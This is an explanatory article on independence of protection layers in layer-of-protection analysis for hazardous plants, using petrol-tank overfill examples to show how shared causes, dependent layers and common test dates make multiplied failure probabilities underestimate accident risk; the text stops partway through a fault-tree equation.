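# Independence of protection layers in layer-of-protection analysis

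## How layer-of-protection analysis works

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a particular accident will happen at a plant that handles dangerous materials, such as a refinery or a fuel depot. The analyst starts with the failure that sets off the accident and works out how likely it is that all the safeguards against it will also fail. Engineers use the result to decide whether the plant has enough safeguards and, if it does not, how reliable an additional one must be. The calculation is a simple multiplication, which is valid only if the safeguards are independent. Roughly, this means that a safeguard is no more likely to fail because the initial failure has happened or because another safeguard has failed.

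### The safeguards on a plant

The first textbook on the method, *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), is by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-funded body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). It lists the usual safeguards of a chemical process, from the design of the process itself to human intervention, and a tank of petrol has most of them.

In normal operation, the basic process control system (BPCS) keeps the level in the tank where it should be. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) includes in the BPCS the level sensor, the electronics, the valve or pump that stops the flow, and the operators who watch the screen and stop the flow. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published this guidance after a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed in 2005 and the vapour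 exploded.

If the level climbs too high, an alarm sounds and an operator responds. HSE requires a protection layer to include means of detecting the danger, deciding what to do, and doing it in time, so the alarm counts as a layer only in combination with the operator and a valve that closes.

The next layer after the operator is an automatic trip, carried out by a safety instrumented system (SIS). The SIS brings the process to a safe state without human action. It has sensors, a logic solver (the controller that reads the sensors and selects the action to take) and final elements, usually valves or pumps, which act on the process. Its designers follow IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries. Each task the system performs, such as closing the inlet valve when the level passes a set point, is called a safety function.

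An analyst has to name the consequence before counting safeguards, because a safeguard against one consequence may not protect against another. A bund, which is a wall around a tank that holds whatever spills, may keep petrol out of the groundwater, but HSE points out that it will not stop a vapour cloud from forming once the tank has overflowed. A relief valve, which protects a vessel by opening when the pressure passes a limit, also does little against a petrol vapour explosion.

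Most of these devices sit idle for months or years, and a fault can stay hidden until the plant needs the device. Analysts therefore express the reliability of a layer as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 fails on one demand in ten. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, so the same layer reduces risk by a factor of 10. For safety functions, the standard groups PFDs into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 runs from 0.1 to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 to 0.001, and each further level, up to SIL 4, is ten times stricter.

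A PFD describes the whole layer, including parts that people don't usually think of as safety equipment. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the example of a relief valve, which is useless if a block valve in the line beside it is closed. Studies by several companies put the relief valve's PFD at between 0.001 and 0.02, but found a chance of 0.01 to 0.04 that someone had left the block valve closed despite a tag saying it was sealed open. The committee behind a later CCPS guideline therefore told plants with such block valves to assume a PFD of 0.1 until they had proved a lower value by audit or fitted a more reliable way of keeping the line open. The textbook's screening value for a relief valve, in AIChE's corrected table, is 0.01. Anyone who uses that value for a relief valve whose block valve has only an ordinary tag may be overstating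 the layer's risk reduction by a factor of ten.

### Why companies devised the method

Plants had layers of protection long before LOPA, but they had no agreed way to decide how many layers were enough. CCPS describes project teams that decided by subjective argument, by emotional appeal and occasionally by who was loudest or most persistent.

CCPS presented LOPA as the "middle ground" between two existing kinds of study. In a qualitative hazard study, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant asking what could deviate from the design and what would follow, then judges whether the safeguards look adequate. Bridges and colleagues think such judgments are often excellent, but they depend on who is on the team. Full quantitative risk assessment uses fault trees, which work backwards from an accident through every combination of component failures that could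 produce it. The analyst can represent a valve that two safeguards share, and the result will account for the sharing, but the work needs specialist software and people who know how to use it. In LOPA, the analyst works with one scenario at a time (one initiating event leading to one consequence) and rounds most values to the nearest power of ten.

Layer-of-protection analysis developed over about a decade. In the late 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, included "sufficient layers of protection" in its code of process safety practice. In 1993 CCPS published guidelines on plant automation that contained an early version of the calculation, as a way to choose the integrity level of a safety function. Several companies then developed the method on their own, and those that discussed their work at a CCPS conference in Atlanta in October 1997 agreed that someone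 should document it. CCPS assembled a team from a dozen companies the following year, and the resulting book came out in 2001.

The standards for automatic trips were developing over the same years. Generowicz's *Functional safety* (2016) dates the American standard ISA S84 to 1996 and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) version of it, IEC 61511, to 2003. LOPA entered the IEC standard in a late 1999 draft of Part 3, the volume of guidance on choosing SILs. Lundteigen and Rausand's *SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods* lists LOPA beside risk matrices, risk graphs and event trees as one of the methods that the functional safety standards offer. The second edition of IEC 61511 dates from 2016, with an amendment to Part 1 in 2017, and IEC (2026) still sells those texts as the current set.

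Bridges and colleagues, two of whom were principal authors of the 2001 book, recall that some early company standards would have imposed a minimum SIL for any accident of a given severity, with little regard for the other safeguards already in place. To counter this, some of LOPA's originators wanted a way to show that a relief valve or an alarm already provided part of the required risk reduction, so that the trip could be simpler or left out. This was reasonable, since an unnecessary trip costs money to build and test. But engineers have therefore credited other layers to justify a weaker requirement for the trip since LOPA began, and this is safe only if those layers provide the protection credited to them.

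The method spread quickly after the book came out. Bridges and colleagues think it likely that analysts have carried out several million LOPAs. They call LOPA the preferred tool in many parts of the world for deciding whether a plant needs a safety function and at what SIL.

### The calculation

In its simplest form, with one initiating event, the formula is

$$f_{\text{event}} = f_{\text{initiating}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \cdots \times \text{PFD}_n$$

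The initiating event is the failure or error that starts the scenario, and its frequency is given per year. The PFDs are probabilities, so the result is also a frequency per year. Teaching slides from Purdue University show the same calculation as a simplified event tree. The path from the initiating event forks at each layer, stopping if the layer works and continuing to the next if it fails. Only the branch on which every layer fails ends in the accident.

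For example, an operator filling a tank with petrol relies on a level gauge to know when to stop. The gauge sticks on average 0.1 times a year. When it does, the displayed level stops rising while the real level keeps rising, so the operator lets the petrol run. Two layers can still stop the flow. The first is a high-level alarm, which should prompt the operator to close the valve, and this layer has a PFD of 0.1. If it fails, an automatic high-level trip with a PFD of 0.01 should shut off the flow.

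| Step | Value | Frequency with which the scenario gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks | 0.1 per year | 0.1 per year (once in 10 years) |
| Alarm and operator response fail | PFD 0.1 | 0.01 per year (once in 100 years) |
| Automatic high-level trip fails | PFD 0.01 | 0.0001 per year (once in 10,000 years) |

Combining the modest failure rates of three ordinary pieces of equipment gives a calculated frequency of 0.0001 overfills a year by this route, which is so low that no one working at the site should expect to see one.

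The inputs are realistic. When an ordinary control loop's failure is the initiating event, HSE requires analysts to assume at least 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. It also limits an alarm that runs through the control system to a risk reduction factor of 10. The trip's PFD of 0.01 is at the strict end of SIL 1, and after Buncefield HSE made fully automatic overfill protection to SIL 1 the benchmark for large petrol tanks.

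A real study covers more initiating events than the stuck gauge in this example. A tank can also overfill because someone miscalculates the space left in it, sends the petrol to the wrong tank, or asks a distant refinery to stop pumping and gets no response. Each of these events has its own frequency and perhaps its own set of working layers. In the full formula that HSE gives, the analyst does the calculation for each event separately and adds the results, so the example's 0.0001 is one term in the sum. Practice varies. Chambers compares this approach with assessing a single initiating event by itself, and describes the choice between them as a common issue for practitioners.

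The full formula also includes enabling conditions, which are circumstances that must hold for the initiating event to matter. A tank can overflow only while petrol is going into it, so an analyst may multiply by the fraction of the year that the site spends filling it. The example assumes the tank is being filled, so that probability is one. Analysts may also convert the frequency of overfills to the frequency of deaths by multiplying by conditional modifiers, which are probabilities such as the chance that the vapour ignites or that someone is within reach of the explosion.

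### From the gap to the trip

To judge the estimate, the analyst compares it with a tolerable frequency. Companies set their own criteria. CCPS found that some fixed a maximum frequency for deaths, some fixed one for fires or for releases of a certain size, and others required a certain number of layers. British sites have firmer guidance from HSE, which treats a frequency below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for a single scenario that could kill between two and ten people. Between one in a million and one in ten thousand a year, the site may accept the risk only if it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

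Suppose that the trip in the example does not exist yet, and that the company will tolerate no more than 0.0001 overfills a year from a stuck gauge. With only the alarm as protection, a stuck gauge would cause 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, overfills a year, which is 100 times the limit. The new safety function therefore needs a PFD no higher than 0.01, so the company orders a trip at the strict end of SIL 1. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes the same step in general terms, with the ratio of the tolerable frequency to the estimated frequency setting the target PFD, and the target PFD setting the SIL.

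HSE notes that, by convention, the team considers the safety instrumented system last, after crediting every other layer. The system is therefore specified to provide whatever risk reduction is still needed, so any mistake earlier in the study carries through to its specification.

If the alarm takes its reading from the gauge that has stuck, it will not sound, because the gauge shows that the tank is not full. The alarm then fails every time, instead of one time in ten as its PFD of 0.1 implies. The demand on the trip is 0.1 a year rather than 0.01, and to reach the target the trip would need a PFD of 0.001, which is the strict end of SIL 2. But the company has already bought a trip with a PFD of 0.01. The tank will therefore overfill 0.001 times a year, ten times the tolerable frequency, although the study shows the target met exactly.

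A second false credit makes it worse. If the team had also claimed a factor of 10 for a manual check of the level, the calculation would have required a trip with a PFD of only 0.1, at the very bottom of SIL 1. With neither the alarm nor the check giving any protection, the true frequency would be 0.01 a year, a hundred times the target. The company would also have left out the equipment that could have made up for the missing protection, because the false credits made it seem unnecessary. By settling for a lower SIL, the plant generally forgoes hardware with a lower failure rate and, as Jahanian notes, stricter rules for engineering, operation and maintenance.

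Errors of this kind are larger than the imprecision LOPA accepts by rounding to powers of ten. If the gauge really sticks 0.07 times a year, or 0.15, the conclusion will usually stand. But counting a layer that is not really there makes the estimated accident frequency at least 10 times too low, and 100 times too low if the layer was supposed to be as good as the trip. Bridges and colleagues, who are otherwise keen to see the method used, therefore allow no exceptions. They write that if the layers are not independent, the analyst cannot use LOPA and must use a fault tree or an event tree instead.

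## What it means for a layer to be independent

A protection layer is independent if its chance of failing stays at the PFD used in the calculation, no matter what started the scenario, which other layers have already failed, or what physical conditions the scenario has created. AIChE's process safety glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario and is not adversely affected by the initiating event or "the action of any other protection layer".

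The word "action" matters because a layer can affect the rest of the calculation when it works as well as when it fails. Suppose a gas alarm sounds when a tank overflows, and the site's procedure sends operators out to look for the leak. HSE warns that such a procedure may put more people within reach of the explosion. If the analyst has also multiplied by the small probability that anyone is near the tank on an ordinary night, that figure is too low, because the alarm has brought people there.

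*Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the process safety consultancy Primatech, also requires a layer to be independent of the conditions that made another layer fail. If frost blocks the sensing line of one level instrument, it may well block the line of a second, even though the two share no parts.

The scenario can also disable a layer physically. An operator may be able to close a hand valve beside the tank in every drill, but after an overfill in still air, reaching the valve could mean walking into a cloud of petrol vapour. HSE does not accept a layer that depends on someone approaching the cloud. It also notes that the vehicles and switchgear used in the emergency response may ignite the vapour, so the chance of ignition is not independent of the overflow.

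### The definition as a conditional probability

Let $I$ stand for the initiating event and $F_k$ for the failure of layer $k$. The frequency with which every layer fails is

$$f_{\text{event}} = f_{\text{initiating}} \times P(F_1 \mid I) \times P(F_2 \mid I, F_1) \times \cdots \times P(F_n \mid I, F_1, \ldots, F_{n-1})$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". This holds for any set of layers, independent or not. LOPA replaces each conditional probability with the layer's ordinary PFD, which is correct if, for every layer,

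$$P(F_k \mid I, F_1, \ldots, F_{k-1}) = \text{PFD}_k$$

If the left side is smaller than the right, the study overestimates the accident frequency, which is a tolerable mistake. A larger left side is dangerous because the study then underestimates the frequency.

The condition covers all the earlier failures together, so checking layers in pairs is not enough. An operator may cope with an alarm when either the control system has failed or a pump has failed to stop, but not when both happen in the same ten minutes.

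Test records are not enough to establish whether a layer is independent. A technician normally tests one layer at a time, with the plant under control and the other layers working. The results help to estimate how often that layer fails in general, but they are little help in estimating how often it fails after a particular initiating event and the failure of the layers before it. In practice, analysts look for ways one failure could lead to another, such as a shared part, a shared cause or a physical effect of the accident itself.

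### Redundancy, diversity, separation and effectiveness

Engineers use several other words for arrangements that make a plant safer, and it is easy to take any of them for independence.

Redundancy means having more than one device for the same job. For example, a trip might have two level sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow, all connected by one logic solver. The trip still works if one sensor or one valve fails. But Bridges and colleagues report that some organizations count this equipment as two safety functions, each with one sensor and one valve, and multiply the two PFDs. The product is too low, because a failed logic solver disables both "functions" and a single cause can affect both sensors or both valves. The correct treatment is to count the equipment as one function, with one PFD that accounts for the redundancy.

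Diversity means using different kinds of device. A radar gauge and a float switch measure level on different principles, so a fault typical of radar gauges is unlikely to affect the float switch. But if both act by closing the same inlet valve, a jammed valve disables both.

Physical separation protects against local damage such as a fire or a collision, but if two shut-off valves at opposite ends of a site both need air from the same compressor to close, a compressor failure can disable both.

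A layer is effective if it can prevent the consequence when working as designed, and it can be independent without being effective. A gas detector at the foot of the tank, wired to its own shut-off valve, might share nothing with the gauge, the alarm or the trip. But it detects petrol vapour only once the tank is already overflowing, and HSE notes that in very light wind a large cloud may persist and remain capable of exploding for some time after the flow has stopped. The detector could be useful against groundwater pollution and still act too late to prevent an explosion.

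### The seven core attributes

Independence is one of seven core attributes that CCPS expects of any layer in a LOPA. AIChE lists the other six as functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. The descriptions in the table follow Primatech's, and the right-hand column shows how each attribute relates to independence.

| Attribute | What it requires | Connection with independence |
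|---|---|---|
| Independence | The initiating event and the other layers do not affect the layer's performance | – |
| Functionality | The layer works in real service conditions and in every operating mode where the hazard can arise, quickly enough, even if other layers have failed | Overlaps with it |
| Integrity | The layer achieves the PFD claimed for it | Sets the PFD, but does not justify multiplying it |
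| Reliability | The layer works to its specification for a stated period | None directly |
| Auditability | Tests and records can confirm that the layer still works and achieves its PFD | Can reveal that independence has been lost |
| Access security | Physical and administrative controls make unauthorized or accidental changes less likely | Helps to preserve it |
| Management of change | The site reviews and approves modifications before making them | Helps to preserve it |

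Independence relies most on functionality, auditability, access security and management of change. Functionality is needed from the start, because a layer that works only while another layer is working is not independent of it. The other three preserve independence later by guarding against problems such as an engineer connecting an alarm to the wrong sensor during a repair, or an intruder using one password to change the settings of both the alarm and the trip.

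Integrity and reliability differ from independence because they describe a layer by itself. An alarm can be fully independent even if it fails every second time. A good PFD is also no evidence of independence, because a trip with an excellent test record can still depend on the instrument whose failure it is meant to catch.

HSE reduces the list to three requirements: a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. It applies all three to every layer in the calculation, whereas the advisory annex to Part 3 of IEC 61511 applies them only to layers that it labels "independent". Under HSE's stricter rule, an analyst cannot take credit for a safeguard by putting it in a lesser category.

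*Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), a conference paper based on more than 15 years of experience with LOPA, reports that analysts, installers and plant operators often confuse these attributes with one another.

### Two standards of proof

The 2009 guidance that HSE published came from the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), a joint body of regulators, trade associations and trade unions. The group accepted two standards for showing that a layer is independent.

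For a simple LOPA, it required complete ("absolute") independence. If a proposed layer shares a sensor, an operator, a valve or any other component with the initiating event or another layer, the analyst must merge the two instead of counting the layer separately. An alarm, for example, consists of a sensor, an annunciator (the device that makes the sound or lights the lamp), an operator and a final element. All four must differ from those in the initiating event and in every other layer.

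Merging usually removes the benefit from the calculation. If the analyst merges the tank's alarm with the ordinary level control, the control function should in principle fail less often, because the alarm gives the operator a second chance. But HSE's minimum failure rate of about 0.09 a year applies to the whole control function, including the operator's response to an alarm. The initiating frequency can therefore hardly fall below the example's 0.1 unless the company designs and runs the whole system to IEC 61511.

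When two layers depend on each other, the analyst has to decide which one keeps its credit. Primatech suggests crediting the one with the higher PFD, to be conservative, or the one that receives the first demand. On the tank, if the alarm and the trip shared a valve, both rules would select the alarm, with its PFD of 0.1. That is more cautious than necessary. The two layers cannot both fail more often than the trip fails, so crediting the trip alone does not understate the risk, as long as its PFD of 0.01 already allows for the shared valve.

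The second standard is sufficient independence. In a more detailed LOPA, a layer may share something with the initiating event or another layer if analysis shows that the sharing does not undermine the risk reduction claimed. The analyst has to examine how each element of the layer can fail, typically with a fault tree, a failure modes and effects analysis (a component-by-component review of possible failures and their consequences) and a human reliability assessment. If the initiating event is a failure of the control function, the analyst usually has to divide it into failures of the gauge, the valve, the operator and so on, because the layer may work after some of these failures but not others. HSE's limit of a factor of 10 also applies to any layer that shares components with a failed control system.

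The choice between requiring complete and sufficient independence can change what a company has to buy. Suppose the tank's alarm has its own level sensor, but the operator filling the tank must also respond to the alarm. Under a standard of complete independence, the alarm gets no credit because the operator is part of the control function that has failed, so the trip must have a PFD of 0.001 to meet the company's limit. Under a standard of sufficient independence, the alarm may get its factor of 10, because a stuck gauge does not stop the operator from hearing a separate alarm and acting on it. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 would then be enough.

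The case for complete independence is largely practical. An engineer can check for shared components using drawings and a list of who does what, without estimating anything new, and a colleague can repeat the check ten years later. HSE states that giving no credit to a control system already involved in the initiating event fully meets IEC 61511. Some companies follow this rule because the alternative is so hard to demonstrate, and some have a policy against crediting two functions from one logic solver. AIChE's glossary equally strictly defines an *Approved Independent Safety Layer (AISL)* as a layer that is "totally independent" of the others and that their failure cannot affect.

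Some analysts find the rule too conservative. It gives no credit for some real protection, as with the operator and the separate alarm, so the company may spend money on a stricter trip when that money would have done more good elsewhere on the site.

The opposite objection seems more serious. Complete independence, as LOPA uses the term, means that the layers share no element, but two layers can meet that definition and still fail together. Two level sensors of the same make, calibrated with the same faulty instrument, share no component but can both misread the level. IEC 61511 therefore uses a broader criterion, which is whether dependent failures, including common-cause failures, are "sufficiently low" compared with the integrity that the layers need. The designer may assess this by judgment or by calculation, but checking for shared components is not enough.

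A standard of sufficient independence is closer to what the conditional probability requires, because dependence comes in degrees. A rule that treats a shared power supply with a reliable backup the same as a shared level sensor loses information about the degree of dependence. The standard is also more realistic for old plants, where separating every component may be impracticable.

The analysis is difficult, and the people who commission it often want a particular answer. HSE says that assessing two functions with a common logic solver is "not a trivial task" and warns against underestimating the dependent failures. A company that cannot support the analysis should credit only one of the functions. HSE also cautions that the more complex the analysis, the harder it may be to ensure that its assumptions remain valid. For example, a fault tree that assumes an operator has no other duties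 will be wrong if a manager later assigns that operator another tank to monitor.

This standard is hard to reconcile with that of Bridges and colleagues, who require a fault tree or an event tree in place of LOPA whenever the layers are not independent. HSE accepts a LOPA that incorporates fault tree results as a legitimate version of the method. Both would have the analyst model the shared parts explicitly, but they differ on whether the result may go back into the LOPA as the PFD of one layer. Bridges and colleagues still allow a little sharing. They would count two control loops that share a backplane (the board that the electronic cards plug into) as separate layers, if everything else is separate and the control system meets the relevant standard.

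Complete independence is the better default because wrongly claiming that a layer is sufficiently independent removes protection, while refusing it credit unnecessarily mostly costs money. A site that departs from this default should be able to produce the supporting analysis, which HSE expects to find in the LOPA records.

### An alarm that reads the stuck gauge

The petrol tank's alarm has a PFD of 0.1, but if it takes its signal from the gauge that has stuck, its probability of failure given the initiating event is 1.

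| | Alarm with its own sensor | Alarm on the stuck gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks | 0.1 per year | 0.1 per year |
| Alarm and operator response fail | 0.1 | 1 |
| Automatic trip fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Overfills by this route | 0.0001 per year (once in 10,000 years) | 0.001 per year (once in 1,000 years) |

HSE explicitly rules out credit for the alarm in this case, even though the alarm itself may have no fault. It will sound at the right level when tested with a working gauge, and its maintenance records may support a PFD of 0.1 or better.

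Some tank monitoring systems can detect that a gauge has stuck and warn the operator. The warning addresses the right fault, but HSE does not count it as a protection layer because these systems are not designed or managed to IEC 61511 and typically rely on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. The analyst may treat the warning only as part of the control function, as one reason to consider the operator more reliable.

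### A relief valve that needs the trip to work

Two layers can be dependent without sharing any hardware. Suppose steam heats a vessel, and a control failure leaves the steam fully on 0.1 times a year. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 shuts off the steam. The vessel also has a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01. The designer assumed that the trip would work, so made the relief valve just large enough for the vapour that the hot contents keep producing after the steam stops.

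Multiplying the figures gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00001 accidents a year. But if the trip fails, the relief valve is too small to stop the pressure rising even when it opens correctly, so its probability of failure given the failure of the trip is 1. This alone produces 0.001 accidents a year. The relief valve must also work when the trip has worked, because some vapour remains, and a valve that sticks shut then adds nearly another 0.001. The total is about 0.002 a year, 200 times the figure in the study. The trip and the relief valve together amount to a single layer with a PFD of about 0.02, which is worse than the 0.01 assigned to each, because both have to work.

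HSE requires a layer to control the hazard without the involvement of any other layer. It lists this requirement under effectiveness, but in its discussion of conditional modifiers it describes a failure to meet it as a lack of independence. The result is the same under either classification.

The analyst might still credit the relief valve against a more severe consequence. Bridges and colleagues note that a vessel is not expected to rupture catastrophically until the pressure reaches three or four times its maximum allowable working pressure, depending on the design code. If a calculation that assumes the trip has failed and the steam is fully on shows that the small relief valve keeps the pressure well below that point, the analyst could count the valve as a layer against rupture, though not against a leak.

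### Valid in one scenario, invalid in another

Primatech points out that the same safeguard may be an independent layer in one scenario and not in another. The tank's alarm is an example. In the table below, the operator who fills the tank also responds to the alarm, using the valve that normally stops the flow.

| Initiating event | Alarm reads the filling gauge | Alarm has its own sensor |
|---|---|---|
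| The gauge sticks | No credit | Credit only if analysis shows sufficient independence |
| The operator forgets to stop the flow | No credit without a detailed analysis of human error | No credit without a detailed analysis of human error |
| The valve fails to close | No credit | No credit |
| Someone else sends petrol to this tank by mistake | Credit possible | Credit possible |

A separate sensor helps only when the gauge has failed. If the valve is at fault, the operator hears the alarm but can't close the valve. If the operator has forgotten the transfer, HSE's simplest approach is to assume that the same person will not respond correctly to the alarm either. This assumption may be too pessimistic, since an alarm is a good reminder, but HSE will accept credit for the recovery only if a human reliability specialist has analysed it.

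After a routing mistake, even the alarm on the ordinary gauge may count as an independent protection layer, because the gauge is working and a different person made the error. If such mistakes also happened 0.1 times a year, they would cause 0.0001 overfills a year with the alarm and the trip in place, while the stuck gauge would cause 0.001. The alarm reduces the overfill frequency by a factor of 10 for routing mistakes but does not reduce it for a stuck gauge. A site register that lists the alarm as an independent protection layer is therefore incomplete unless it also lists the initiating events against which the alarm counts.

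## Why multiplying failure probabilities goes wrong when layers share causes

If two layers share a cause of failure, the product of their PFDs underestimates the probability that both fail. The error may be a few per cent or a factor of a hundred, depending mainly on how reliable the shared part is compared with the protection the layers are supposed to provide together.

### The term that LOPA leaves out

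Let $F_1$ equal 1 if the first layer fails when needed and 0 if it works, and define $F_2$ in the same way for the second layer. The average value of $F_1$ is the first layer's PFD. The product $F_1F_2$ equals 1 only when both layers fail, so its average is the probability that they fail together. By the definition of covariance,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 + \text{Cov}(F_1, F_2)$$

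The probability that two layers both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus the covariance between their failures. The covariance is zero if the layers are independent, and positive if the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. LOPA multiplies the individual probabilities and omits the covariance.

A small covariance between two layers' failures can matter a great deal because the product of their PFDs is also small. Two independent layers with PFDs of 0.1 fail together with probability 0.01. A covariance of 0.01 doubles that probability, although the correlation is only about 0.11, where 1 means that the layers always fail together. Engineers would not see the difference in ordinary test records, because 50 joint tests would produce an average of one double failure instead of half of one.

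Dependence may even make a plant seem slightly more reliable from day to day. With a covariance of 0.01, the chance that at least one of the two layers is unavailable falls from 0.19 to 0.18, while the chance that both are rises from 0.01 to 0.02. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, proves the same formula and notes both effects. Assuming independence overestimates how often at least one part of the system fails and underestimates how often redundant parts all fail, which is the outcome redundancy is meant to prevent.

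The error is limited because the joint probability of failure cannot exceed the smallest PFD. The petrol tank's alarm and trip have PFDs of 0.1 and 0.01, so the product is 0.001 and the true joint probability is at most 0.01, which means the product is at most 10 times too low. For three layers with PFDs of 0.1 each, it is at most 100 times too low. These limits hold only if the PFDs are still correct after the initiating event.

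### A shared element sets a floor

Suppose that two layers share one element, such as a valve, with a PFD of $c$. The remaining parts of each layer are private to it, and have PFDs of $a$ and $b$. The layers fail together if the shared element fails, or if it works and both sets of private parts fail:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = c + (1-c)ab$$

This assumes that the private parts are independent of each other and of the shared element. The first layer's overall PFD is $c + (1-c)a$, and the second's is $c + (1-c)b$. Subtracting their product from the joint probability gives the covariance, $c(1-c)(1-a)(1-b)$, which is positive whenever the shared element can fail and the private parts can work.

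If two layers each have a PFD of 0.1 and share an element with a PFD of 0.01, the unshared part of each layer has a PFD of about 0.091. The probability that both layers fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091 × 0.091, or about 0.018. Multiplying the two layer PFDs, as in LOPA, would give 0.01. The table extends the calculation to more layers and to a shared element with a lower PFD.

| Layers, each with a PFD of 0.1 | Nothing shared | Shared element with PFD 0.01 | Shared element with PFD 0.001 |
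|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |

If the shared element has a failure probability of 0.01, the second layer still reduces the probability that all the layers fail from 0.1 to 0.018. The third reduces it only to 0.011, and the fourth makes almost no difference. Further layers cannot bring it below 0.01, because they all fail when the shared element fails. The study's estimate, however, falls by a factor of 10 with each layer, so the error grows with the amount of protection the plant appears to have.

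With two layers in place, replacing the shared element with one ten times more reliable lowers the probability of joint failure to 0.011, and so does adding a third layer instead. If the layers' PFDs stayed at 0.1, an engineer who looked only at the product would see no benefit in the better element and would always choose the third layer.

The last column shows when sharing is tolerable. A shared element with a PFD of 0.001 raises the joint failure probability of two layers by only 8 per cent, which disappears in LOPA's rounding. With three layers it doubles the probability, and with four it increases it by a factor of 11. The element's PFD therefore has to be small compared with the product of the PFDs of all the layers that depend on it, and comparing it with each layer separately is misleading. If the tank's alarm and trip shared an element with a PFD of 0.001, that would be a tenth of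 the trip's PFD and a hundredth of the alarm's, yet the two would fail together with probability 0.0019, nearly double the product of their PFDs.

The comparison helps quantify the requirement in IEC 61511 that dependent failures be "sufficiently low". It also helps explain why the standard limits how many layers an analyst may credit to one control system. Like shared equipment, poor maintenance management can disable several layers, though it is difficult to assign it a PFD.

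### An initiating event that disables the layer

The error is greatest when the initiating event is the failure of a layer's sensor, as with the tank alarm that reads the stuck gauge. The shared sensor has already failed, so $c$ is 1, and the formula gives a joint failure probability of 1 for all the layers that rely on it, however reliable their other components are.

In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) of HSE analyses a petrol tank that ships fill about 50 times a year. The analysis gives the high-level alarm a PFD of 0.1 when the initiating event is one of three human errors, such as choosing the wrong tank, and a PFD of 1 when it is a failure of the gauge or the inlet valve. If an analyst wrongly used 0.1 for these two failures as well, the estimated frequency of an explosion like Buncefield would fall only from 0.000022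 to 0.000018 a year, because the human errors contribute most of the total. The tank would need an additional SIL 2 safety function either way. The effect of a false credit therefore depends on how much its scenario contributes to the total.

A less obvious shared element in the same worksheet affects all five initiating events. The worksheet credits a field operator's separate check of the level with a PFD of 0.1, and an automatic high-level trip with another 0.1. But a field operator who finds the level too high stops the flow by setting off that same trip. Unless the operator's command reaches a different valve by a different route, the two layers share a valve and perhaps a logic solver.

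If the shared equipment has a PFD of 0.01, the two layers fail together with probability 0.018 instead of 0.01, and the additional safety function still falls within SIL 2. If the shared equipment accounts for half of the trip's PFD, or 0.05, the joint probability is 0.053. The total frequency is then about five times higher, and the additional safety function needs a PFD of about 0.0009, which is SIL 3. Chambers devised the worksheet to make a different point, about adding up initiating events, and warns against using its figures elsewhere. Still, an experienced reviewer handled the stuck gauge correctly in an example where a second dependence is easy to miss.

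### Layers tested on the same day

Even layers with no common part can be dependent if technicians test them at the same time. Suppose hidden failures occur in a device at a constant rate $\lambda$, and technicians find and repair them all at a proof test every $T$ years. At time $t$ after a test, the probability that the device has already failed is approximately $\lambda t$. This probability rises from zero to about $\lambda T$ before the next test, and its average, about $\lambda T/2$, is the PFD.

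A demand may come at any time between tests. If two such devices have the same test date, both are at their best just after it and at their worst just before the next one. The probability that both have failed at time $t$ is $(\lambda t)^2$, and its average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{\lambda^2T^2}{3}$$

Multiplying the two PFDs gives $\lambda^2T^2/4$, but the correct value is larger by a factor of 4/3. For devices with a PFD of 0.1 and a yearly test, the probability that both have failed rises from zero to 0.04 over the year and averages 0.013, while the product of the PFDs is 0.01. The two devices are independent at any given moment, but both are more likely to have failed as the time since the last test grows, so their failures are correlated over the year as a whole.

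The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2024) gives the general correction for $K$ devices as $2^K/(K+1)$. The association derived this formula for redundant devices within one safety function, but the same mathematics applies to separate layers tested on the same date. The correction factor is 2 for three layers and 3.2 for four.

A site can remove this error by changing the test calendar. If technicians test the second device halfway between tests of the first, the method in the 61508 Association's *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2024) gives an average joint probability of $5\lambda^2T^2/24$, which is slightly below the product of the two PFDs. For two devices with PFDs of 0.1, the joint probability falls from 0.013 to 0.0083. Staggering can also reveal a shared fault sooner. The 61508 Association halves its allowance for shared causes when two devices have staggered tests,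 but only if technicians who find a fault in one device also test the other.

In a LOPA, the effect of test timing is usually smaller than these factors imply. Much of an alarm's PFD comes from the operator, whose chance of missing the alarm does not grow steadily between proof tests. If hidden equipment faults account for 0.02 of the alarm's PFD of 0.1 and for all of the trip's PFD of 0.01, testing both on the same day raises their joint failure probability by about 7 per cent.

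### Fault trees count the shared part once

Multiplication goes wrong because it counts the failure of a shared part once for each layer, as if the part had to fail several times. A fault tree avoids this by breaking each layer into its components before combining the probabilities.

Suppose that the gauge on the petrol tank has stuck, and that the alarm and the trip both rely on the same inlet valve. The alarm layer fails if its sensor fails ($A$), the operator does not respond ($O$) or the valve does not close ($V$). The trip fails if its sensor fails ($S$), its logic solver fails ($L$) or the valve does not close ($V$). In the algebra of fault trees, a plus sign means "or" and multiplication means "and", so the condition for an overfill is

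$$(A + O + V)(S + L + V) = V + (A + O)(S + L)$$

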